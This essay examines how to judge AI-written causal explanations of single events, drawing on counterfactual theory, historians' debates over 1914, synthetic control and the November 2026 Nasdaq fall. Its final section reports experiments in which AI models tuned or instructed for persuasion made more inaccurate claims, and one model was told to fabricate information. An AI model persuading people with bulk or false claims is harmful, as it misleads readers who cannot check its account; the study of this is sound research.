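# Judging AI Explanations of Events That Happen Only Once

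## Why a claim about a single event cannot be checked by rerunning it

People ask AI systems why a war began, what a tax cut achieved, or why a market fell. The answer is usually a causal explanation of one event, which is unusually hard to grade. A mathematician can check an AI system's proof, a programmer can run its code, and anyone can check a forecast once the date has passed. But an explanation of something that happened only once includes a claim about what would have happened otherwise, which nobody can observe. Researchers have tried to get around this by comparing the answers with published studies, building artificial worlds that they can run twice, asking panels of experts, and having AI systems argue against each other in front of a judge. We should assess each method by whether it would mark down an explanation that is convincing but wrong.

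### The Nasdaq on 5 November 2026

On Thursday 5 November 2026 the Nasdaq Composite, an American share index heavy with technology companies, fell 5.5%, its worst day since April 2025. Journalists offered explanations within hours. In its closing report, published by The Straits Times as *Blue tsunami wipes out US$2.5 trillion from Nasdaq* (2026), Reuters blamed the Democrats' sweeping victory in Tuesday's midterm elections, which investors feared would stall the building of AI data centres. Reuters added that higher interest rates had already made it harder for smaller firms to raise money. Its earlier report, published by The Korea Times as *Gathering AI storm clouds doom tech stocks to darkest day* (2026), gave the same two causes, along with doubts about the return on the enormous sums going into AI. The Associated Press, in BNN Bloomberg's *A wipeout for AI stocks sends Wall Street reeling*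 (2026), described borrowing costs as an existing worry and the elections as a new one. Karee Venema, in Kiplinger's *Nasdaq Plunges 1,421 Points, Dow Slides 1,833 Points in Tech Rout*, put high valuations first.

The timing is a little awkward for the election story. Americans voted on Tuesday, and on Wednesday Wall Street had its best day in three months, though the chipmaker Nvidia lost 3.2%. The crash came on Thursday. Oreskovic (2026), in *Tech stocks are suffering their biggest selloff since Covid*, writes that the reality seems to have hit investors harder that day, as early signs of the new conditions appeared. Meta's president had said on Wednesday that building data centres in the United States would get harder, and on Thursday a usually bullish analyst brought forward the date at which he expected growth in the industry's capital spending to peak. This explanation may be right,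 but the election story would have looked even better if shares had crashed on Wednesday, and if they had crashed the following Monday, somebody would probably have used a remark from the weekend to explain the delay.

Suppose an AI system is asked why the Nasdaq fell and answers that the Democrats' victory in the midterms caused the fall. *Effects of Causes and Causes of Effects* (Dawid and Musio, 2021) approaches questions of this sort by starting from the "but for" test, which courts sometimes use. Under that test, the answer is true if the Nasdaq would not have fallen as it did without that victory. A statement like this, about what would have happened had some fact been different, is called a counterfactual.

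The claim's wording leaves a lot open. Dawid and Musio discuss a woman who took 80 mg of a drug daily for three years and then developed diabetes. We could compare her case with one in which she took no drug, took 40 mg a day, or took 80 mg a day for only two years. Each choice gives a different counterfactual world and possibly a different answer. "But for the Democrats' victory" is ambiguous in the same way. It could mean that the Republicans held both chambers of Congress, that they held only one, or that the Democrats won everything while the local ballot measures against data centres failed. "Would not have fallen" could mean no fall, a fall of 2%, or the same fall a week later.

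The explanations also don't exclude one another. If investors would have shrugged off the vote had credit been cheap, and shrugged off expensive credit had Republicans controlled Congress, then the crash needed both causes, and it makes little sense to ask what percentage of it each one caused.

### Potential outcomes

Statisticians usually express this problem in terms of potential outcomes. Holland (1986), in *Statistics and Causal Inference*, gives every unit of study (a person, a household, a plot of land) two of them. In simplified notation, Y(1) is the outcome if the unit is exposed to the cause, and Y(0) is the outcome if the same unit is not exposed. The effect of the cause on that unit is the difference, Y(1) − Y(0). Because the unit is either exposed or not, nobody can observe both outcomes, and therefore nobody can observe the effect. Holland called this the fundamental problem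 of causal inference.

He described two ways to deal with this problem. The "scientific solution" assumes that units stay the same. Someone flicks a light switch, sees the lamp come on, flicks it back, and concludes that the switch works the lamp. That is reasonable if the lamp hasn't been flickering by itself, but it relies on an assumption about what the lamp would have done if the switch had been left alone, which nobody observed. The "statistical solution" estimates an average effect instead of the effect on a single unit. Researchers expose some units, leave others alone, and compare the group averages. If the units are assigned sensibly, ideally at random, the difference estimates the average effect over the population.

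Neither solution helps much with 5 November. The first would require another morning when the market was exactly as it was that Thursday, but after a different election. The second would require many comparable elections, and even then an analyst would learn only their average effect on share prices.

That average is a general causal claim, which describes the usual effect of a kind of cause ("rate cuts reduce unemployment"). A single-case causal claim concerns one particular event ("this rate cut prevented this recession"). Courts treat the two separately. Dawid and Musio describe a 2014 lawsuit against Pfizer in which more than three thousand women claimed that the company's drug Lipitor had given them type 2 diabetes. They had to prove first that Lipitor can cause diabetes, and then that it had caused theirs. The court found the general claim unproven for doses of 10, 20 and 40 mg but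 open to consideration at 80 mg. It examined the single-case claim for two women chosen as test cases. Neither could establish that Lipitor had caused her diabetes, and Pfizer won.

As Dawid and Musio point out, the second question is odd because no later event will settle it. A doctor who asks whether a patient will develop diabetes can wait to find out. But once the patient has taken the drug and developed the disease, the doctor knows both facts and is still uncertain whether the drug caused the disease.

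### Three levels of question

The computer scientist Judea Pearl sorts questions like these onto a "ladder of causation" with three rungs. Questions on the lowest rung, association, are about how often two things occur together. For example, how often do technology shares fall in the week that a party hostile to data centres wins an election? The answer is written as P(Y | X), the probability of Y among cases where X occurred.

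The second rung concerns intervention, or what would happen to Y if somebody set X from outside, written P(Y | do(X)). This can differ from P(Y | X) because of confounders, factors that influence both the supposed cause and the outcome. If a doctor gives one of two treatments mostly to sicker patients, that treatment will look worse even if both work equally well. In the market example, high interest rates might turn voters against the party in power and also lower the share prices of indebted companies. Election results and crashes would then be correlated without either causing the other.

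Counterfactuals are on the third rung. They concern P(Y(0) = 0 | X = 1, Y = 1), the probability that the outcome would not have happened without the cause, given that the cause and the outcome both occurred. An intervention question, on the second rung, is about what a vote like this would do. A counterfactual question also takes into account that the crash happened, which is evidence about how fragile the market was that morning.

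*Counterfactual Causal Inference in Natural Language with Large Language Models* (Gendron, Rožanec and colleagues, 2024) describes an AI system that tries to answer "what if" questions about events in the news. A language model reads news articles and draws a graph of which events caused which. It then infers the hidden background conditions from what happened (abduction), changes one event in the graph (intervention), and works out the consequences (prediction). The researchers then faced Holland's problem, that only one factual world can be observed. Real events also have too many entangled causes for people to write out a reliable answer by hand. So the researchers had the language model evaluate its own graphs of the news stories, and they measured accuracy on small invented worlds in which the right answer follows from the stated rules. *Better Think Thrice* (Lin, Xu and colleagues,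 2026) starts from the same difficulty, that counterfactual outcomes are by definition unobservable.

### What a perfect trial leaves open

A toy example shows that no amount of data from good experiments would settle a claim about a single case.

Let X be a treatment (1 if given, 0 if not) and Y an outcome (1 if it happens, 0 if not). Each case has a hidden fair coin flip U, which came up 0 or 1 before anyone decided on the treatment. In model A, Y = U, so the treatment has no effect. In model B, Y = X xor U, which means Y is 1 when exactly one of X and U is 1.

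| Hidden coin | Model A, untreated | Model A, treated | Model B, untreated | Model B, treated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| U = 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| U = 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

In a perfect trial with a million cases, flawless randomisation and no dropouts, half of the treated cases and half of the untreated cases would have the outcome under either model. The average effect would be zero under both models, so no larger trial could distinguish them.

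Suppose the outcome happened in a treated case. Under model A, the coin must have landed on 1, and the outcome would have happened without the treatment too. Under model B, the coin must have landed on 0, and the outcome would not have happened without the treatment. The two models therefore predict the same value for every number the trial can produce, but they imply opposite answers about whether the treatment made the difference in each case. Model B's average effect is zero because the treatment causes the outcome in half the cases and prevents it in the other half. Mixtures of the two models fit the trial equally well, so the probability that the treatment made the difference in this case could be anything from 0 to 1.

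Usually the data narrow the range somewhat. *Probabilities of Causation* (Tian and Pearl, 2013) defines the probability of necessity as the third-rung quantity above, the chance that the outcome would not have occurred without the cause, given that both occurred. It then derives the tightest limits that frequencies can place on that probability. Suppose a perfect trial finds the outcome in 60% of treated cases and 40% of untreated ones. Each case belongs to one of four types: it has the outcome either way, only if treated, only if untreated, or never. Out of 100 cases, the first two types must add up to 60, and the first and third to 40.

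One way to satisfy this is for 40 cases to have the outcome either way, 20 to have it only if treated, none to have it only if untreated, and 40 never to have it. Of the 60 treated cases with the outcome, 20 have it because of the treatment, so the probability of necessity is one third. The sums also work if no cases have the outcome either way, 60 have it only if treated, and 40 have it only if untreated. All 60 then have it because of the treatment, so the probability is 1. The trial's results are consistent with both probabilities and every value in between.

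When there is no confounding, the lower limit is the larger of 0 and 1 − 1/RR, where RR is the risk in the treated group divided by the risk in the untreated group. The upper limit is the share of untreated cases without the outcome divided by the share of treated cases with it, capped at 1. Courts have often asked for a risk ratio above 2 before holding someone responsible. That rule is cautious because a ratio above 2 guarantees a probability above one half, but a ratio of 2 or less doesn't rule one out. Our ratio is 1.5, and the treatment may still have been necessary in every treated case that had the outcome.

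If we assume that the treatment never prevents the outcome in anybody, the third type is empty and the probability of necessity is exactly one third. That assumption is believable for some drugs, but it is a claim about individual cases, and the 60 and 40 are equally compatible with its being false. More detailed data can also narrow the range. The 2026 paper *Bottleneck strata for bounds on probabilities of causation* cites a breast-cancer study of 192 patients in which Kuroki and Cai sorted the patients by their recorded characteristics to bound a related quantity, the probability that a patient has the outcome if treated and lacks it if untreated. Sorting cut the upper limit from 0.237 to 0.168 but left the lower limit at zero.

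The drug cases are easier because there is a trial to draw on, though to apply its limits to one woman, Dawid and Musio have to assume that she resembles the people in it. The 5 November of the crash happened only once, so there is no population to supply figures like the 60% and 40%. Anyone explaining the crash has to rely on a theory of how markets work and decide what to hold fixed in the imagined world, a choice that Dawid and Musio call "a matter of imagination rather than science". They give the example of American states that sued tobacco companies for the health costs of concealing the dangers of smoking. If the companies had disclosed the dangers, more people would have quit and lived longer, which might have cost the health services more. The suit makes sense only if one imagines people who are healthier but die at the same age as before.

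### Scoring an answer without an outcome

The way forecasts are graded shows what is missing for explanations of single events. The Brier score takes the squared difference between each stated probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it didn't) and averages these over all the questions. Lower is better. If a forecaster gives 80% to an event that happens and 30% to one that doesn't, the squared differences are (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 and (0.3 − 0)² = 0.09, and the score is their average, 0.065. Someone who always answers 50% gets 0.25.

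Now ask two AI systems how probable it is that the Nasdaq would have fallen at least 5% that Thursday if the Democrats had lost. One answers 90% and the other 10%. One of them deserves a score of 0.01 and the other 0.81, but there is no outcome to put into the formula, so nobody can tell which is which. Good forecasts elsewhere don't settle it either. A forecaster who believes model A and one who believes model B will both give 50% for every new case, treated or not, and both will score 0.25 for as long as they care to go on. (A forecaster can even do well by following a confounder, with the causes quite wrong.)

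We can still test the methods used to judge explanations by giving them two explanations of the same event, one true and one false, matched in length, fluency, plausible detail and confidence. For the crash, one might be that the vote brought down a market that would otherwise have held, and the other that the market was about to fall anyway and the vote only gave reporters something to write about. A method passes if it scores the false explanation lower. The matching matters because false explanations are often also badly written, so a method that rewards good writing would seem to detect falsehood. It would then fail on false explanations that are convincing enough for judges to accept.

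This test requires knowing which explanation is false, and nobody knows that for 5 November. Historians and social scientists have always faced this problem, and they have criteria for telling good counterfactual arguments from bad ones. Researchers who want a numerical score need an answer key, a record of correct answers to compare the judgments with. They can choose events whose causes they already know, usually because they built the world in which the events happen, or they can settle for a substitute key, such as the findings of published studies or the verdict of a panel of experts.

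## How historians and social scientists argue about single cases

Historians have long named causes for wars and revolutions, and some have denied that they need counterfactuals to do so. Early in the twentieth century, the German historian Eduard Meyer considered whether certain wars would have broken out if Hannibal, Frederick the Great or Bismarck had decided differently, and called the question unanswerable and superfluous. But Meyer also thought it made no difference who fired the two shots that set off the street fighting in Berlin in March 1848, because the city was so tense that any accident would have started it. The sociologist Max Weber pointed out that Meyer was answering the kind of question he had called superfluous, since he was claiming to know what would have happened without the shots.

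### Three accounts of a cause

Weber thought historians reason this way whether they admit it or not. They divide a situation into components, imagine one of them missing or altered, and ask whether the outcome would have been the same in the respects they care about. If it would, the component was causally unimportant. *Counterfactuals, Causal Inference, and Historical Analysis* (Levy, 2015) quotes him as saying that "in order to penetrate to the real causal interrelationships, we construct unreal ones". To do this, historians need facts about the situation, taken from the sources, and general rules about how people tend to react.

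The rules rarely give certainty, so Weber distinguished "adequate" from "chance" causation. Conditions are an adequate cause of an outcome if they would have produced it in most of the circumstances we can imagine adding to them. On Meyer's reading, the tension in Berlin was an adequate cause of the fighting. If somebody could show that the city would very probably have stayed quiet without the shots, we would have to attribute the revolution to the shots, as a case of chance causation. Weber compared adequate causes to a loaded die, which favours one side however the player shakes the box. But he did not expect historians to attach numbers to these judgments, because nobody can repeat March 1848 a thousand times and count the outcomes, as we can with a die.

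He accepted that historians may reach conclusions by intuition and present them vividly, but warned that an account without established causes behind it is a historical novel. When somebody challenges an account, its author must be able to take it apart and produce the facts and rules it rests on.

In 1973 the philosopher David Lewis gave counterfactuals a more exact meaning. He ranked the ways the world might have been by how closely they resemble ours. "If C had not happened, E would not have happened" is true if some world in which neither happens is closer to ours than any world in which E happens without C. For Lewis, C causes E if E depends on C in this way, or if a chain of such dependences connects them. He needed the chain for cases with a backup cause, such as a second gunman who is ready to shoot if the first loses his nerve. The victim dies either way, so the first gunman's shot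 fails a simple "but for" test. Lewis can still count it as a cause because, once the first gunman has fired and the second has put his gun away, the death depends on the bullet in flight, which depends on the shot.

On Lewis's account, we find the closest world by keeping history as it was until just before the event C, letting a small miracle prevent C, and then letting the laws of nature run. Virmajoki (2024), in *On the Function and Nature of Historical Counterfactuals*, objects that this gives a historian little help in working out what would have followed. An explanation must be true of the closest worlds, but the explainer still has to find out what happens in them.

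James Woodward's 2003 account uses interventions, which are closely related to Pearl's do(X). *Everything You Need to Know About Historical Counterfactuals* illustrates it with a barometer. If the reading had dropped because the air pressure did, there would have been a storm, but if somebody had pushed the needle down with a finger, there wouldn't have been. Only pushing the needle counts as an intervention, because falling pressure affects the weather by a route that doesn't go through the barometer. Woodward requires an explanation to answer "what-if-things-had-been-different questions". A narrative of July 1914 that lists the ultimatum, the mobilisations and the declarations of war in the correct order doesn't yet explain the war, because it doesn't show which of those steps would have changed the result if they had been different.

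Woodward's account also helps with vague questions. In *Squeezing Water out of Stones*, Virmajoki (2020) describes having oatmeal for breakfast and asks what would have happened if there had been none in the kitchen. The question is vague because it doesn't specify why the oatmeal is missing. If nobody had gone shopping, there would have been no bread either, but there would have been bread if the children had eaten the oatmeal. Virmajoki answers that we should imagine the oatmeal gone and everything else in place. If we ask for the most likely way it could have gone missing, we are asking about something else, such as the shopping.

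### Six criteria and the outbreak of war in 1914

These accounts explain what a causal claim means, but readers also want to know whether to believe a particular claim. Fearon (1991), in *Counterfactuals and Hypothesis Testing in Political Science*, observed that political scientists with few cases to compare routinely tested their theories against imagined cases in which the cause was absent, although it was unclear whether this method was legitimate. In 1996 Philip Tetlock and Aaron Belkin proposed six criteria for judging such arguments, which Levy and others have since revised.

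The outbreak of the First World War is a good case to try them on. On 28 June 1914 Gavrilo Princip shot Archduke Franz Ferdinand, the heir to the throne of Austria-Hungary, in Sarajevo. Austria-Hungary, encouraged by Germany, used the killing as a pretext for war with Serbia, and within six weeks most of the great powers of Europe were fighting. In *What's So Different About a Counterfactual?*, Lebow (2000) imagines that the archduke came home alive, and in later work he argues that the war would then almost certainly not have happened. For comparison, the historian Niall Ferguson argued in *The Pity of War* that a more militaristic Germany might have averted the war, because a larger army would have made it feel safer.

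**Clarity.** The author has to specify the cause, the outcome and the path between them. "If the archduke had survived" could describe several situations. Levy points out that Princip might have missed, killed only the archduke's wife, or never fired after the failed bomb attack earlier that day, or there might have been no plot at all. Austria-Hungary would have reacted differently to each. "No war" could mean no war between Austria-Hungary and Serbia or no world war, either that summer or for the next several years.

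More detail is not always better, because each added detail makes the story less probable. Lebow shows this with a parody in which Mozart lives to sixty-five and thereby prevents both world wars. Mozart invents a style that rivals romanticism, other artists imitate it, the political ideas of the Enlightenment survive, nationalism stays mild, and Germany and Austria-Hungary develop differently. None of the steps is absurd. But if there are six of them, and each has an 80% chance of following from the one before, the whole chain has a probability of 0.8⁶, or about 26%. (I would call 80% generous for the first one.)

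**Compatible assumptions.** Anyone who imagines one fact changed has to make assumptions about the rest of the world, and those assumptions must fit together, a requirement philosophers call cotenability. The standard example of failure is Robert Fogel's study of American railways, which argued that the economy would have grown almost as fast without them, partly because Americans would have dug more canals and developed the car earlier. Jon Elster replied that a country with the technology for cars would also have had the technology for railways.

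Ferguson's claim has a similar weakness. He imagines Germany with another 300,000 soldiers, as General Ludendorff had proposed, but apparently assumes that France and Russia would not respond. Lebow notes that if each of them had expanded its army by half that number, the German general staff would have been no better off.

Under the criterion of **minimal change to history**, the imagined world should differ from ours as little as possible. The archduke's survival meets this criterion well. Princip's accomplice had already missed, and Princip had given up when the archduke's car stopped in front of him because the procession had taken a wrong turn and needed to back up. Levy thinks that, beforehand, the plot was more likely to fail than to succeed. Ferguson's larger army meets the criterion poorly, since Ferguson concedes that the extra spending was politically impossible in 1913.

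Virmajoki doubts that this rule should apply everywhere. If a war depended on some deeply rooted fact, that fact explains the war, however much history we would have to rewrite to remove it. I think Virmajoki is right about explanation, but the rule is still useful in practice. Levy's example is the claim that a democratic Soviet Union would have prevented the Cold War. Whatever could have made the Soviet Union democratic by 1945 would have changed so much else that nobody could attribute the difference to democracy.

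**Fit with theory.** An accepted generalisation must link the changed fact to the outcome. Ferguson's argument needs the generalisation that stronger states behave more peacefully, and Lebow finds no grounds for it in the book. It seems at least as likely that a larger army would have made German leaders more confident of winning. Lebow's own claim relies on the theory that states are tempted to attack when a rival is gaining on them. He argues that by 1917 Russia's growth would have forced Germany to drop the Schlieffen Plan, which called for defeating France before Russia could mobilise. With a defensive plan, Germany would have had less reason to strike first in any later crisis.

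International relations has few established laws and many contested theories. Tetlock and Belkin admitted they found it disturbing that "each school of thought can foster its own favorite set of supporting counterfactuals".

**Fit with statistics.** Some statistical evidence bears on 1914, though indirectly. Benjamin Jones and Benjamin Olken compared assassination attempts that succeeded with attempts that failed. Whether a bullet hits is largely luck, so the two groups should otherwise be similar. Levy reports that successful attempts, unlike failed ones, affected the likelihood of war and of institutional change. This supports the general claim that killing leaders can matter. But Franz Ferdinand was an heir, not yet a ruler, and an average over many assassinations doesn't show what this one did. Levy would accept other evidence where statistics are missing, such as documents showing what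 leaders meant to do.

**Testable implications.** Tetlock and Belkin's last criterion is that the generalisation must predict something observable. If fear of a growing rival drove Germany to war in 1914, then other powers in that position should have started wars too, and German leaders should have been discussing Russia's growth before the assassination in Sarajevo. Virmajoki warns that such tests are slow and rarely conclusive, because a prediction may fail due to a false auxiliary assumption rather than a false theory.

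Levy adds several requirements, including one that weakens Lebow's argument: an analyst must consider whether something else would have put history back on its old course. The best-known example comes from the Vietnam War, which the United States escalated after an attack on its base at Pleiku in 1965. McGeorge Bundy, the president's national security adviser, compared such attacks to streetcars, because anyone who missed one could count on catching the next. Levy thinks the same holds for 1914. Lebow's picture of 1917, with a stronger Russia and a Germany on the defensive, is plausible, but German leaders would have found it plausible too, and so would have had a strong reason to start a war before it came true.

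The two counterfactuals begin with the same missed shot and reach opposite outcomes. Both are reasonably clear and consistent, change very little, and use the same theory about rising rivals. Levy proposes choosing between them by comparing them directly, starting with whether the other conditions that favoured war in 1914 would have lasted another two or three years. That seems a good question to me, but we can't answer it with the six criteria. We can easily reject Ferguson's larger army on those criteria, but we can't settle the disagreement between Lebow and Levy.

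### Process tracing

To get further, researchers look for traces that a cause would have left on its way to the outcome, such as memos, diaries, orders and minutes. Political scientists call this process tracing. Many of them now describe it as updating a probability on evidence with Bayes' rule. If p is the probability of the claim before the search, then after finding a piece of evidence it becomes

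p × P(evidence | claim true) ÷ [p × P(evidence | claim true) + (1 − p) × P(evidence | claim false)].

Suppose we start at even odds on the claim that German leaders chose war in 1914 because they feared Russia's growth. If the claim is true, there is perhaps a 95% chance that we would find worried discussions of the Russian army in their papers from the preceding years. But generals worry about foreign armies anyway, so we might find such discussions half the time even if the claim is false. This is a "hoop" test, because the claim has to jump through it to remain plausible. If the papers contain no such discussions, the probability that the claim is true falls to 0.05 ÷ (0.05 + 0.50), or 9%.

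A "smoking gun" test works the other way round. An example would be a private note from July 1914 in which the chancellor writes that he will risk war now because Russia will be too strong by 1917. People rarely write such things down, and papers get lost from archives, so the chance of finding the note may be only 30% even if the claim is true, and perhaps 2% if it is false. Finding it would raise the probability of the claim from 50% to 0.30 ÷ (0.30 + 0.02), or 94%.

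| Test | Chance of finding the evidence if the claim is true | Chance if it is false | Belief after finding it | Belief after not finding it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hoop | 95% | 50% | 66% | 9% |
| Smoking gun | 30% | 2% | 94% | 42% |

The table shows why an account full of suitable details may deserve little credit. Most details in a good historical narrative are hoop evidence. They fit the claim but would fit several rival claims nearly as well, so passing the test only raises the claim's probability from 50% to 66%. The figures are also the analyst's own estimates. If a chancellor who wanted war for other reasons might well have used Russia as an excuse, the 2% should perhaps be 15%, and the smoking gun then raises the probability to 67% instead of 94%. Finding five notes also doesn't multiply the effect if four of them copy the first.

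Evidence of this kind can overturn a popular explanation. After the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, former members of the Kennedy administration and many scholars held that the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, had sent missiles to Cuba because he thought Kennedy was weak. There was no evidence for this, but it was a convincing story with a lesson about standing firm. According to Lebow, it helped shape later decisions, including the American intervention in Vietnam. The explanation lasted for over twenty years, until Soviet material that came to light in the Gorbachev era indicated that Khrushchev had overestimated Kennedy's resolve. He expected an invasion of Cuba and hid the shipment because he feared that the American navy would stop it.

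Lebow acknowledges that he and Janice Gross Stein searched archives in four countries and interviewed former officials, but still had no hard evidence of the motives for some of the main decisions in the crisis. Even good evidence of a motive doesn't establish that the outcome depended on it. The chancellor's note would prove that he feared Russia, but not whether he would have gone to war without that fear, to support Austria-Hungary.

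### Synthetic control

Where the outcome is a number recorded year after year, researchers can estimate the missing world directly. An early method was to project the past forward. The historian Jay Winter wanted to know how British war deaths were distributed by age. As Lebow describes it, Winter used pre-war life insurance records to calculate how many people in each age group would have died between 1914 and 1918 in peacetime, and compared this with the number who did. The weakness is that peacetime might not have resembled the years before it. (The influenza of 1918 comes to mind.)

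The synthetic control method uses data from other places as well as from the past. In 2015, Alberto Abadie, Alexis Diamond and Jens Hainmueller used it to study how German reunification in 1990 affected the income of West Germans.

They began with a pool of "donors", in this case sixteen other wealthy countries that had not just absorbed a poorer neighbour. No single country resembles West Germany closely enough, so they built a weighted average of several. The weights can't be negative and must add up to one, and a computer chooses them so that the average matches West Germany before 1990 in income per head and in things that help to predict it, such as investment, schooling and trade. The result was 42% Austria, 22% United States, 16% Japan, 11% Switzerland and 9% Netherlands. For each later year t, the estimated effect is the gap between the real country and the synthetic one:

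effect in year t = Y(West Germany, t) − Σ w(j) × Y(j, t),

where Y is income per head and w(j) is the weight of donor country j.

Next they checked that the synthetic country matched the real one before reunification, because the later comparison would be useless otherwise. The two tracked each other closely for those three decades, then diverged after 1990. Between 1990 and 2003, West German income per head averaged about 1,600 dollars a year less than in the synthetic country, roughly 8% of West Germany's 1990 level.

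Finally, the researchers ran placebo tests, which look for effects where there should be none. They first pretended that reunification had happened in 1975, and no gap opened after that date. They then pretended that it had happened in each of the sixteen donor countries in turn. None of these countries showed a gap after 1990 as large, relative to the error in its fit before 1990, as West Germany's. If one picked a country at random from the seventeen, the chance of getting the one with the largest relative gap would be 1 in 17, or about 6%. This is decent evidence, and the strongest this test could give with only seventeen countries.

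The method also assumes something that cannot be tested, that the weighted average would have kept matching West Germany after 1990 if the country had stayed divided. This would be false if something else had hit West Germany alone in those years, or if reunification had affected the donors. For example, if Austrian firms profited from new customers in eastern Germany, synthetic West Germany, which is 42% Austrian, would look too rich, and the estimated loss would be too large. The close fit before 1990 makes the assumption believable, but the assumption concerns what would have happened afterwards without reunification, which is Holland's missing outcome.

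The method does count against some fluent explanations. Someone who argues that reunification quickly enriched the West Germans has to explain the gap away. But the method can't identify which part of reunification did the damage, so an eloquent but mistaken story about the exchange rate for East German marks could still fit the estimate. The method also needs donors that escaped the event, and it would be hard to find a set of comparable European powers that escaped the war of 1914.

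### Whether counterfactuals only serve their authors

Many historians distrust counterfactuals. E. H. Carr called them "parlour games", and Levy summarises the complaints: authors choose their turning points arbitrarily, speculate about what follows, and arrive at the conclusion they wanted. Richard Evans developed the last point in his 2013 book *Altered Pasts*, where he found wishful thinking throughout counterfactual history. According to History News Network's *So Ductile Is History in the Hands of Man!*, one of his main targets was Ferguson, who wrote a bestselling defence of the British Empire and also argued that if Britain had let Germany win the First World War, it could have prevented the rise of fascism and communism and kept its empire.

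Lebow likes counterfactuals, but he is as critical as Evans of Ferguson's suggestion that a German victory could have led to something like today's European Union. For that to happen, Russia would also have had to lose, and the defeated countries would have had to accept a Europe that Germany organised to benefit others too. Germany would have had to become a liberal country and want no further wars or colonies. Ferguson gives no chain of reasoning that leads to this outcome. The choice of comparison can also depend on who is making it. Lebow remarks that the Allied victory looked good from the boardrooms of London and New York but was a disaster for Polish Jews, because a victorious Germany would almost certainly have had no Hitler.

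The main reply to historians who reject counterfactuals is that they use them anyway. Carr, for example, held that Stalin had hijacked the Bolshevik Revolution, which implies that socialism would have developed differently without him. Virmajoki argues more generally that a sequence of events alone does not distinguish causes from things that merely came earlier, so anyone who accepts causal explanations in history, as Evans does, has already accepted counterfactuals. Evans still tries to exclude some of them. He says that Fogel removed the railways from a statistical model to measure their contribution, and that this is different from imagining an America without them. *Everything You Need to Know About Historical Counterfactuals* answers that measuring the contribution means asking what would have happened without the railways.

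I think that reply succeeds in showing that Carr could not avoid counterfactuals, but it doesn't do all that its supporters want, because it gives us no reason to believe any particular one. Evans is surely right that a claim about the next few months is better supported than one about the next eighty years. In *Telling It Like It Wasn't*, the literary critic Catherine Gallagher makes roughly this distinction. History News Network reports that she thinks critics have confused counterfactual analysis, such as Clausewitz's study of the options open to a commander, with alternate histories that change one event to produce a more glorious future.

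Counterfactuals can also count against the role of chance and great men, though critics often see them as a device for people who believe in both. Frank Harvey examined whether a President Al Gore would have invaded Iraq in 2003. He looked at Gore's beliefs, Gore's likely advisers, the failures of American intelligence and the pressure of public opinion, and concluded that Gore probably would have. Virmajoki is not troubled that each school has its own counterfactuals, and would map the possible pasts that each theory allows. Such a map may be useful to historians, but it is less helpful to someone who must rate one of two explanations below the other.

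### What a fluent writer can satisfy without being right

Suppose an AI system has written both explanations of 1914, one in which the archduke's survival prevents the war and one in which the war comes by 1917 anyway. At most one of them is right, but a careful writer can state the cause and the outcome precisely, avoid contradictions, and keep the chain of events short even in a false explanation. Those requirements rule out only careless work, including some of Ferguson's. Fitting an explanation to theory is not much harder when there are several respectable theories to choose from.

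The test of minimal change to history can mislead a judge more easily, because it involves facts. A judge can confirm the wrong turn in Sarajevo, but it shows only that the archduke could easily have lived. Levy treats the plausibility of the starting point and the plausibility of what follows as separate questions. A reader who has just checked six accurate details about the motorcade may be too quick to accept the story's claims about 1917.

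The other criteria need something from outside the text: statistics on comparable cases, a prediction that could have failed, a document that would be surprising if the claim were false, or a series of figures from countries that escaped the event. A writer can fabricate any of these. An invented diary entry can read as well as a real one, so a document helps only if the judge checks the archive or has someone else check it. Such checks eventually discredited the Khrushchev story. The dispute between Lebow and Levy is harder to settle, since they can read the same German documents and still disagree about what the men who wrote them would have done in 1917.

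## Experiments on how wrong explanations convince people

Most people who ask an AI system why something happened will only read its answer, not check it against the archive as a historian could. It therefore matters how well they can tell a true account from a false one that reads just as well. Psychologists have studied this for decades, and since 2024 several groups have run large experiments in which AI systems do the persuading.

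### The conjunction effect

In 1982 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked professional forecasters how likely it was that the United States and the Soviet Union would suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. A second group judged a longer story, in which the Soviet Union invaded Poland and the two countries suspended relations. The second group gave the higher probability on average, a result psychologists call the conjunction effect. Adding the invasion makes the story less probable, because relations could also be suspended without an invasion, but it makes the story easier to believe by supplying a reason for the break.

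People can easily make the same mistake with explanations of past events. Suppose somebody explains the crash of 5 November in three steps: the vote convinced investors that local governments would block data centres, the investors therefore cut their forecasts of growth, and funds that had borrowed heavily then had to sell. If each step has a probability of 80%, the whole story has a probability of about 51%, by the same arithmetic as in the Mozart parody. The bare claim that the vote caused the crash must be at least as probable, because the vote could also have caused it in some other way. Yet the three steps sound much more like an explanation than the bare claim does.

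### Facts in bulk

*The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, *Science*, December 2025) reports three experiments on what makes AI systems persuasive. The experiments involved 76,977 adults in Britain, 19 language models and 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100, discussed the issue with a model instructed to argue for one side, and rated the statement again. The conversations lasted nine minutes on average. The researchers measured the effect against a control group that had no such conversation.

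A typical conversation moved opinion by roughly nine points. Talking to GPT-4o had an effect 41% larger than reading a 200-word message from it, and over a third of a conversation's effect remained a month later. Larger models persuaded somewhat better, but training and instructions made more difference. Training a model further for persuasion (post-training) raised its effect by as much as 51%. The most successful method used a second model to predict which of at least twelve candidate replies would shift the participant's opinion most, and sent that one. Tailoring the argument to the individual, which many people had feared most, added less than half a point.

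The researchers also gave the models one of eight instructions on how to argue. Telling a model to focus on facts and evidence worked best, and its effect was 27% larger than that of just telling the model to be persuasive. Telling it to appeal to the listener's moral values worked less well than just telling it to be persuasive. To find out why facts worked, the team counted 466,769 checkable claims across the conversations. A language model with web search graded their accuracy, after the team had tested its grades against those of professional fact-checkers. Each additional claim was associated with a gain of about 0.3 points. The number of claims accounted for 44% of the variation in persuasion across all the conditions, and for 75% among models that commercial developers had post-trained.

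Most of the claims were accurate, but accuracy was lower under the conditions that made the models more persuasive. When the March 2025 version of GPT-4o was instructed to use facts, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. The researchers estimated that combining everything that increased persuasion would raise the average number of claims per conversation from 5.6 to 22.5, and the share that were inaccurate from 16% to 30%.

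One might conclude that lies persuade better than truths, but the experiments point to a different reading. The team told one model outright to use fabricated information. It made more false claims and persuaded no better. And among conversations with the same number of claims, those with more false ones were no more persuasive. It seems that people respond to the quantity of apparent evidence, and that a model pushed to produce a great deal of it starts to get things wrong. (The claim counts are still partly correlational, since an instruction to use facts may change other things about a conversation too.)

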